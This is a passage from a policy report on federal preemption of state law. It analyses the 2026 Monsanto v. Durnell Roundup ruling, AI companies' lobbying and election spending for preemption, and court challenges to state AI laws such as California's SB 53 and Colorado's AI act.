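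Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether FIFRA allowed these suits. Under *Bates*, a court had to compare the state's duty to warn with a federal requirement, but it was unclear which one. The Ninth Circuit in 2021 and the Eleventh Circuit in 2024 used FIFRA's general ban on misbranding and let the suits continue, because state and federal law both required adequate warnings. The Third Circuit used the label the EPA had approved for Roundup. That label had no cancer warning, so the court held in August 2024 that a state could not require one. State courts in Oregon and California had also allowed the suits, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026).

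### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of a cancer risk. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the award by 7 votes to 2.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority, which included the liberal justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Both sides accepted that a state's duty to warn is a labeling requirement, so the case depended on what federal law required. Kavanaugh concluded that it required a manufacturer to use the label the EPA had approved and not to change it without the agency's permission. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add a cancer warning, a requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal one.

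Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a patient sued the manufacturer of a balloon catheter that burst during his heart procedure. Federal law bars state requirements for medical devices in nearly the same words that FIFRA uses for labels. The Court held that FDA approval through the agency's strictest review creates federal requirements for a device, and a lawsuit cannot impose different ones. Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA's approval of a pesticide label must have the same effect.

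The Eleventh Circuit had rejected that comparison because FDA approval is a rigorous finding that a device is safe and effective, while EPA registration is only initial evidence that a pesticide complies with FIFRA. Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, said at oral argument that the FDA receives "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA does, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026).

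The majority also answered Durnell's other arguments:

- **Missouri and FIFRA both require adequate warnings.** Kavanaugh wrote that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality," in a passage that the law firm Dechert quotes, and ignored the EPA's specific decisions about Roundup.
- **FIFRA says that registration is no defense to an offense under the act.** The majority read this provision as applying when the EPA enforces the act, not when a private person sues under state law.
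- **Labels can fall behind the science.** The majority pointed out that companies must report new evidence of harm and that anyone can petition the EPA to review a pesticide and then challenge its decision in court.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by the conservative Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the real federal requirement was the ban on misbranding, which continues to apply after the EPA approves a label. The agency's judgment that a label is adequate can be wrong or become outdated. A state jury could therefore find a label inadequate without adding to what FIFRA already required.

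Jackson had a strong argument from *Bates* that EPA approval alone should not block a claim. If it did, the Court would have had no reason in 2005 to send the peanut farmers' case back for a closer comparison of state and federal law, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The majority replied that *Bates* concerned how well a product worked, which the EPA had not checked, whereas the agency had studied whether glyphosate causes cancer. This explains the different results, but nothing in the *Bates* test limited it to claims about how well products work.

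Monsanto had also argued that it could not obey both Missouri and federal law. According to *Supreme Court* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), Jackson replied that it could do so "by stopping sales" of Roundup. She also thought federal law allowed Monsanto to add a cancer warning without asking the EPA first. The majority did not need to decide whether Monsanto could obey both laws, because the express preemption clause had settled the case.

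Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but questioned in a concurrence whether FIFRA is constitutional. He doubted that Congress has the power to regulate pesticides so broadly or to let the EPA make rules backed by criminal penalties. He also doubted that an agency's decision can count as the "supreme Law of the Land." If the Court accepted that last point, it would undermine the ruling he joined, which let an EPA decision displace state law.

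Herz considers the dissent's reading of FIFRA plausible and the dispute a narrow one about a single statute's wording. The federal government has read that wording both ways. It told a California court in 2000 that FIFRA allowed failure-to-warn suits, argued the opposite in *Bates*, and reversed its position again under President Biden.

### The claims that remain

People can still sue over a pesticide's design, a manufacturing defect, careless testing or a broken warranty. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell adds that some fraud claims may survive, depending on the facts and state law. Targ and colleagues think those fraud claims would have to concern something other than the label.

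Design-defect claims may be a poor substitute for failure-to-warn claims. In *Bates*, the Court cited a chemical industry group's brief for the point that most improvements in pesticide safety come from better warnings and instructions, not from changes in design. A plaintiff who argues that Roundup's design was defective also has to persuade a jury that Monsanto should have made a different product, which is a bigger demand than adding a warning to the label.

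Lawyers will probably dispute which cases the ruling covers. Wiley expects some to argue that *Bates* should apply instead of *Durnell* because the EPA never looked closely at the particular risk that harmed their client. States might also create new kinds of lawsuits over pesticide injuries, although manufacturers would challenge those too.

### What courts and Congress have done since June

In *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court later ordered a Missouri appeals court to reconsider another judgment against Monsanto in light of *Durnell*. In October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in the first Roundup verdict since the ruling. The plaintiff had claimed design defects, negligence and fraud.

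On November 20 a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement that Bayer had proposed in February, before the ruling. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* that Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on a person's age, illness and exposure. The settlement also covers people who used Roundup before February 2026 and become ill later. Some lawyers for cancer patients think the payments are too small, while others think their clients could have received nothing after *Durnell*. The approval could still be appealed.

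Immediately after the ruling, Representatives Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a bill to overturn it. Herz wrote in July that the bill was "going nowhere."

Before the ruling, Bayer had asked state legislatures to protect companies that used EPA-approved labels, but most of those bills stalled, according to an opinion piece in Balls & Strikes. Axios' *Pesticide liability fight shifts to Congress, Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the fight had moved to Congress and the Supreme Court by February 2026. The Court then gave Bayer much of the protection it had sought from the states.

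### Whether lawsuits changed labels or products

More than ten years of lawsuits did not lead to a cancer warning on the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. The EPA opposed such a warning and told manufacturers in 2019 that a glyphosate label carrying California's cancer warning would count as misbranded. California had listed glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017, but federal courts blocked the state's warning requirement for it on free speech grounds.

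The lawsuits led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells for home use, because many claims came from people who had used the product on their lawns and gardens. Bayer said it made the change to reduce the risk of lawsuits and had no concerns about safety. Whether the change made gardeners safer depends on whether glyphosate was harming them and how risky the replacement ingredients are. Farmers can still buy Roundup with glyphosate, although Bayer considered withdrawing it from the American farm market because of the legal costs.

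Strongarm's label changed much faster. Before the 2001 growing season, Dow obtained EPA approval for a new label in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico with an instruction not to use the product on soil with a pH of 7.2 or higher. Dow did this after farmers complained but before they sued. The possibility of a lawsuit may have encouraged the company to act, but the prospect of losing customers would have too.

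An appeals court predicted in 1984 that damages suits would reveal new dangers and lead manufacturers or the EPA to improve labels. Neither the Roundup nor the Strongarm case shows a verdict having that effect. But a company that adds a warning early for fear of being sued may never appear in a court record, so these cases could understate how much lawsuits affect labels.

According to *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides*, the EPA has started far fewer cancellations in recent years, and most pesticides that leave the American market do so because companies withdraw them voluntarily. Fear of lawsuits could be one reason for these withdrawals, but so could weak sales or private pressure from the EPA.

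### Juries and scientific review

The argument for juries is that they can examine evidence an agency missed or never received. The EPA depends heavily on data from the companies it regulates. A Supreme Court brief available from the Office of Senator Cory Booker calls state lawsuits "a necessary backstop in a manufacturer-driven regulatory system." Plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal documents. Documents released in the Roundup litigation suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write an influential 2000 review of glyphosate's safety without being named as authors. The journal retracted the review in 2025.

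An agency can also face political pressure. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal officials to secure the country's supply of glyphosate herbicides, calling them a cornerstone of American agriculture. The EPA, part of the same administration, has to decide whether glyphosate is safe. It could still judge the science fairly, but people have reason to want someone else to check its work.

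Supporters of the ruling answer that juries are badly suited to this job. Larry Ebner, a lawyer who favors preemption, calls *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* a victory for "sound science" (Ebner 2026). Twelve people without scientific training hear from experts chosen by each side and must decide what caused one person's cancer. Different juries reached opposite conclusions about Roundup. If glyphosate does not cause cancer, verdicts against it could push farmers toward more expensive or more harmful ways of killing weeds.

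In *Bates*, Dow and the federal government warned that juries would create a "crazy-quilt" of labeling rules. The Court found no evidence that this had happened during decades of lawsuits, and noted that the EPA had welcomed the suits for much of that time. But *Bates* came before the Roundup verdicts, which showed how expensive disagreement among juries can be. Bayer had set aside $16 billion for Roundup cases before agreeing to the latest settlement.

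Glyphosate is a difficult example for supporters of juries because regulators in many countries have studied it and reached the same conclusion. Lawsuits are more valuable when an agency has hardly looked at a risk or a company has hidden evidence of one. *Durnell* may block some of those suits too. According to Dechert, the Court treated registration as reflecting the EPA's considered judgment that a label contains all the necessary safety warnings. If lower courts apply that reasoning to every registered pesticide, a product whose risks the EPA barely examined would get the same protection as glyphosate.

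### Scoring pesticide labels

The law preempted state requirements in two steps, so the table scores the 1972 clause and the 2026 ruling separately.

| Measure | 1972 clause | *Durnell* ruling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest state rule before preemption | No clear leader; state labeling laws generally followed the 1947 federal act | A duty to warn of cancer, enforced by juries in several states |
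| Rule that bound most of the country afterwards | EPA-approved labels, and damages suits where courts allowed them | EPA-approved labels, with no cancer warning for glyphosate |
| Years until the next tightening | At most 16 (Congress sped up overdue safety reviews in 1988) | None in the first five months |

The 1972 clause probably did not lower standards, because the same law strengthened federal regulation and let states keep restricting the sale and use of pesticides. *Durnell* removed a reason for companies to ask the EPA for stronger labels, though it did not change any existing label. It is too early to know whether companies will ask less often.

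Courts have also changed the reach of the 1972 clause several times without any major change to its wording. For at least a decade, companies either did not argue that it blocked damages suits or lost when they did. After *Cipollone* in 1992, most federal appeals courts that considered the question blocked failure-to-warn suits. *Bates* allowed some of them again in 2005, and *Durnell* blocked those over cancer warnings on Roundup in 2026.

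## Why companies ask for federal preemption

Companies that have long resisted federal regulation sometimes start asking for it, as carmakers did in the 1960s when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own emission limits. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian offered an explanation in 1985, which *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) calls defensive preemption theory. According to this theory, a company usually prefers no regulation, so it opposes federal rules at first. Once states threaten to pass inconsistent and increasingly strict laws, it seeks the mildest federal rule that will displace them. Elliott and his co-authors argued that the car and soft-coal industries helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws for this reason.

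### How costly a federal rule a company would accept

On this theory, a company should back a federal ceiling if complying with it would cost less than complying with the state laws the company expects to face. The cost of the state laws includes duplication, which is the extra work of meeting overlapping requirements separately, such as reporting the same incident to several states in different formats.

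Suppose ten states are each considering a law that would cost an AI developer $5 million, and each law has a 40 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is 10 × 0.4 × $5 million, or $20 million. If the developer also expects to spend $6 million on duplicated compliance work, it gains from any federal ceiling that costs it less than $26 million, which could be much more demanding than any one state's law.

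Now suppose only one state is considering such a law. The company's expected cost is $2 million, with no duplication across states, so it would prefer a federal rule only if that rule cost less than $2 million. A company could therefore oppose a $10 million federal rule one year and lobby for the same rule a few years later, after more states have taken up such laws, without having changed its mind about regulation.

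The developer would accept a federal rule costing it up to $26 million, but it would ask for one costing much less. It would prefer a $1 million rule to a $25 million one, and it would prefer a moratorium on state laws with no federal rule to either.

The example also assumes that each state law adds a separate $5 million, which is doubtful for the frontier AI laws because a developer can use much of the same safety framework and testing in every state. If one $5 million program satisfied all ten laws, the developer would pay for it only once. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is more than 99 percent, so the expected cost would be about $5 million instead of $20 million. Even with the full $6 million of duplication, the developer would reject a federal rule costing more than about $11 million. When states copy one another's laws, companies have less reason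 to accept a strict federal rule.

The theory explains what companies want better than it predicts what Congress will do. DeShazo and Freeman argued that state climate laws were leading both industry and environmentalists to ask for federal action, and that Congress was likely to pass a law with tradable emission permits soon. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

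### What different motives predict

A company may want state laws preempted because it wants uniform rules, weaker rules, protection from lawsuits or a barrier to rivals. A company with more than one of these motives may accept a costlier federal rule. If the federal rule in the example also blocked lawsuits that the developer expected to cost $15 million, it would accept a rule costing up to $41 million. Any of the four motives can lead a company to ask for "one national standard," but what it wants in that standard depends on the motive.

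| Motive | What the company would seek | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | One national rule, even one as strict as the leading states' | Support for a moratorium with no federal rule |
| Weaker rules | The mildest federal rule, or none | Support for a binding federal rule stricter than most states' |
| Protection from lawsuits | Limits on damages claims | Acceptance of a clause preserving those claims |
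| A barrier to rivals | Duties that cost smaller or newer companies more | Support for exempting those companies |

Companies in other industries have sought federal preemption to get uniform rules, weaker rules or protection from lawsuits. Chemical companies accepted stricter federal regulation in 2016 in return for uniformity. Carmakers seem to want weaker rules as well as uniform ones, since they asked a court in 2026 not to bring back federal climate standards. Bayer mainly wanted protection from lawsuits over Roundup, since states already could not change its labels.

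The desire to create a barrier to rivals is harder to document, and governments can have it too. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older industrial states used federal minimum standards to gain an advantage over less developed states. On his account, states already moving toward regulation had their own reasons to want federal rules, whatever companies wanted.

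### What AI companies have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. In March 2025, OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, in a submission to the White House (Lehane, 2025). Companies would let the government test their models and would get federal contracts, warnings about security threats and freedom from state AI laws, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI did not ask Congress for binding safety rules to replace the state ones, although it acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, according to the National Law Review.

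OpenAI also tried to reduce duplication without preemption. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal is consistent with wanting uniform rules, but it would also have let developers substitute a voluntary agreement for a state requirement.

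Google asked the White House in March 2025 to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development." It wanted a national framework focused on security, but preferred existing regulations to new laws for AI applications, according to Axios (2025). That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ten-year moratorium.

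Meta has also tried to influence the states directly by setting up super PACs in August and September 2025 to back state politicians friendly to the AI industry. These groups can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta would have had less reason to set them up if it had expected Congress to preempt state laws soon, so it may have been preparing for preemption to fail.

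The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The network started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium.

Anthropic took a different position at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency law that could later replace state ones. In September the company endorsed California's SB 53. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would preempt the three state frontier laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it is much weaker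 than the Obernolte–Trahan bill and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Replacing state laws with a federal one was consistent with Amodei's 2025 proposal. But in 2025 the alternative to state laws was no regulation, and by October 2026 Congress had a stronger federal bill before it.

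Anthropic may also have had a motive for the draft that defensive preemption theory leaves out. Hashim thinks the company was trying to protect itself from a federal administration that had already targeted it. A company with that worry would want a statute that limits federal officials as well as states.

### How well the companies' reasons fit their conduct

Companies say differing state laws slow innovation and help China. OpenAI warned that such laws risked "undermining America's leadership position," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, told the White House that a 50-state patchwork would create "impossible compliance burdens" and that start-ups were delaying their AI plans because of uncertainty.

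The number of proposed laws supports the companies' concern. Fortune reported that 741 state AI bills were pending when OpenAI made its request, and that many overlapped. Texas and California, for example, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI. By the end of March 2025, the count had passed 781.

The number of pending state AI bills exaggerates the burden that companies faced, so a company deciding whether to support preemption should weigh each bill by its chance of becoming law. States passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025, which means fewer than one in five of the bills could have succeeded, and many of the successful ones had little to do with developers. The number also counts weak and strict bills equally.

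The companies' requests in 2025 fit a wish for weaker rules better than a wish for uniform ones. A company that cared only about having one rule should have been as happy with a national version of the strictest state law as with a weaker one. But OpenAI proposed a voluntary framework, and lobbyists for Google and Meta supported a moratorium on state laws without a federal rule to replace them. The companies did not hide their wish for weaker rules. According to TechTarget, OpenAI called state laws "overly burdensome," which is a complaint about strictness as well as variety. Someone who thinks AI regulation is generally harmful could sincerely favor weaker rules.

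OpenAI also said it wanted protection from liability. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that the government could give companies that volunteered their models for review "liability protections including preemption" of state rules. He did not say whether those protections should cover lawsuits by people injured by AI. A statute that displaced only the frontier laws would not protect a company from most such lawsuits, so any liability clause in a federal bill is a good test of how much companies care about that protection.

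Critics of Anthropic suspect that it wants to hold back rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the researcher James Andrew Lewis told the New York Post (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The California law that Anthropic endorsed is poorly suited to this purpose because nearly every start-up is exempt from its heaviest duties, but it could still put large rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic first published its own safety framework in 2023, so complying with a law that requires one would cost it less than a large developer starting from nothing would have to spend.

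Supporters of preemption, such as Untereiner (2007) in testimony to a Senate committee, argue that a single set of rules makes it easier for small businesses to enter a market. That could explain why investors in start-ups want preemption. It is a less convincing explanation for Google and Meta, which have large legal departments and would lose an advantage if compliance became easier for everyone. If they want preemption, they probably expect to save more from weaker or simpler rules than they would gain from burdens on smaller companies.

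### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, also puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million and Microsoft's at about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly spending first exceeded $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

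Spending on lobbying has kept rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

None of these figures shows how much companies spent on preemption. Federal disclosures list the issues lobbyists worked on but do not divide the money among them. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists also worked on digital assets and tax, and Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The increase in spending fits the theory because the three states passed their frontier laws during this period, but companies also had more federal business overall.

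### The 2026 midterm elections

Election spending was much larger. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026: *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future's rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

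Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in that network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. The condition limits how the group can use Anthropic's money directly, but a group that receives $40 million for public education can save its other money for elections.

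Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher total of more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. This includes money that the groups had not spent or did not use on congressional races.

The networks spent the most on the congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

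A company can benefit from opposing the author of a state law even if Congress never preempts state laws. If other state legislators conclude that writing AI laws will damage their careers, fewer laws will pass. In the ten-state example, cutting each law's chance of passing from 40 to 20 percent would save the developer $10 million in expected costs. Bores's defeat may have deterred some legislators, but Illinois adopted the strictest of the three frontier laws in the first two weeks of July.

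After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

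White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The results are weak evidence about AI money in particular, because cryptocurrency groups accounted for about two-thirds of the spending, and because Democrats won control of Congress and many of the losing candidates were Republicans. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

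The elections could make companies more willing to accept a strict federal rule. If the chance of each law passing in the ten-state example rose from 40 to 60 percent, a federal rule would be worth accepting at a cost of up to $36 million, up from $26 million. But a Democratic Congress may demand stricter federal rules, which gives companies a reason to seek a deal before it takes office in January 2027.

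## How courts would judge attempts to block state AI laws

Opponents can block a state AI law without a new act of Congress if they persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The Trump administration and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both tried this. Most of the arguments are weak against a transparency law such as California's SB 53, but the free speech argument is a serious threat. Congress could override such laws much more easily by passing a statute, and whether injured people could still sue would depend on the statute's wording.

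### What Executive Order 14365 has produced

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. A president acting alone cannot override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not displace Texas's rules on criminal appeals without authority from Congress. Trump's order instead directed federal officials to look for other ways to block state AI laws.

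| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished around May |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Cannot apply to any state until the list exists |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): say when its ban on deception preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft issued in July |
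| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Deadline depends on the list |

The law firm Jenner & Block (2026) noted in its May newsletter that the Commerce Department's list was still missing. The delay matters because the funding conditions and the FCC's deadline both depend on the list.

The Attorney General created the task force in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Another law firm, Baker Botts, expected slow progress because Commerce would have to refer a state law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to block the law. But the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado without waiting for the list. It did not immediately tell reporters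 whether the suit was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's 2024 AI act and its duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department argued that the act denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

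No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27 the court approved an agreement to pause the case. The agreement also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and Colorado replaced the act in May. xAI plans to request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues, and has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations to do so. The state may not penalize violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had scheduled a hearing on the regulations for October 26. The court docket showed no injunction request by mid-November.

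The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may be unable to enforce it for some time. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as protecting only xAI, although the wording of the court's order is not limited to xAI. Either way, a lawsuit has delayed enforcement of a state AI law before any court has found a legal flaw in it.

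xAI and the Justice Department will probably have to rewrite much of their case, because the new law dropped the duty of care that they attacked. Their equal protection argument would not help them against SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks and not how AI treats different groups.

xAI had less success in Minnesota. In July the company challenged a state law that bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

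### State laws that affect companies elsewhere

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

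Trump complains in his order that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win in court. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their methods were outside California. Pork producers also said that the industry could not easily separate pork bound for California from the rest.

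The Supreme Court ruled against the producers 5–4. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how companies behave in other states. The four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits. Most justices kept the *Pike* test for future cases.

SB 53 should survive this test. It treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, and several of the largest are based in California. Publishing a safety plan is cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and it could prevent mass deaths. A developer could object that it cannot make a separate model for California, but the pork producers lost with a similar argument.

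California would have more difficulty defending SB 53 if it applied the law to a developer with no office or customers in the state. The pork rule covered only meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally. A court might see applying the law to such a developer's internal models as direct regulation of conduct in another state. Few large developers could make this argument, because most have an office or customers in California.

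### Free speech and mandatory disclosure

A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Usually, when a law dictates what someone says | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
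| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*. The choice of test can therefore decide the case.

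xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, is an early test of how judges will choose. The law makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries would help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from certain medical data.

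Bernal nevertheless used the *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has mostly limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that was not enough for a preliminary injunction. The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013. The safety plans it requires are mainly for the public and the state rather than for customers choosing a product, so a court might not regard them as commercial speech. The plans also contain judgments, not just facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risks their services posed to children, because it made the companies "opine on" harmful content. Developers could argue that SB 53 similarly makes them opine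 on catastrophic risk.

California would have good answers. The children's law required companies to judge other people's expression, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it tests and secures its own product. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit struck down mandatory reports on how social media companies handled topics such as hate speech, but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, which make up much of a safety framework. Preventing mass deaths would also count as a compelling interest under the strictest test, though the state would still have to show that it needed each disclosure.

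A free speech ruling against SB 53 would probably not invalidate all of it, because the duty to follow a safety framework regulates conduct. The Illinois requirement to hire an auditor does too. But the duty to follow a framework would matter much less if the public and the state could not see the framework.

The same ruling would also restrict Congress. Preemption only moves the power to make rules from the states to the federal government, and the First Amendment limits both. If courts held that California could not require safety plans, a federal law requiring them would face the same objection, as would the disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider. Companies that want a national transparency law to replace state ones therefore have a reason to hope xAI loses.

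Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes two opponents of the suit who expect California to win. One, Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, worries that repeated requests for injunctions could still make state laws stop and start unpredictably. The Knight First Amendment Institute has asked the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. A ruling that applied *Zauderer* broadly would make SB 53 much easier to defend in court.

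### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. The protection applies when a claim would treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court threw out a suit over false advertisements that an anonymous user had posted in Kenneth Zeran's name.

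An AI developer could not use this protection against SB 53, because the law requires the developer to describe its own safety practices and does not hold it responsible for anyone else's words.

Section 230 is more relevant to state laws on what chatbots say. A company might argue that a chatbot's answer repeats information from websites or from the user. But anyone who helps create information counts as one of its providers, and a language model usually writes new sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it should not protect the output of generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

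### Whether the FCC or FTC could override state laws

A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The Supreme Court enforced this limit against the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), after the agency tried to override state accounting rules for local telephone service.

The FCC lost a similar fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 it repealed its rules and tried to stop states from adopting any. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the agency could not preempt state rules in an area where it lacked authority to regulate. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge.

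The FCC would have the same problem with SB 53. Its authority covers communication by wire and radio, and no statute clearly extends it to how companies build and test AI models. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so the FCC would have to persuade judges that Congress gave it this power.

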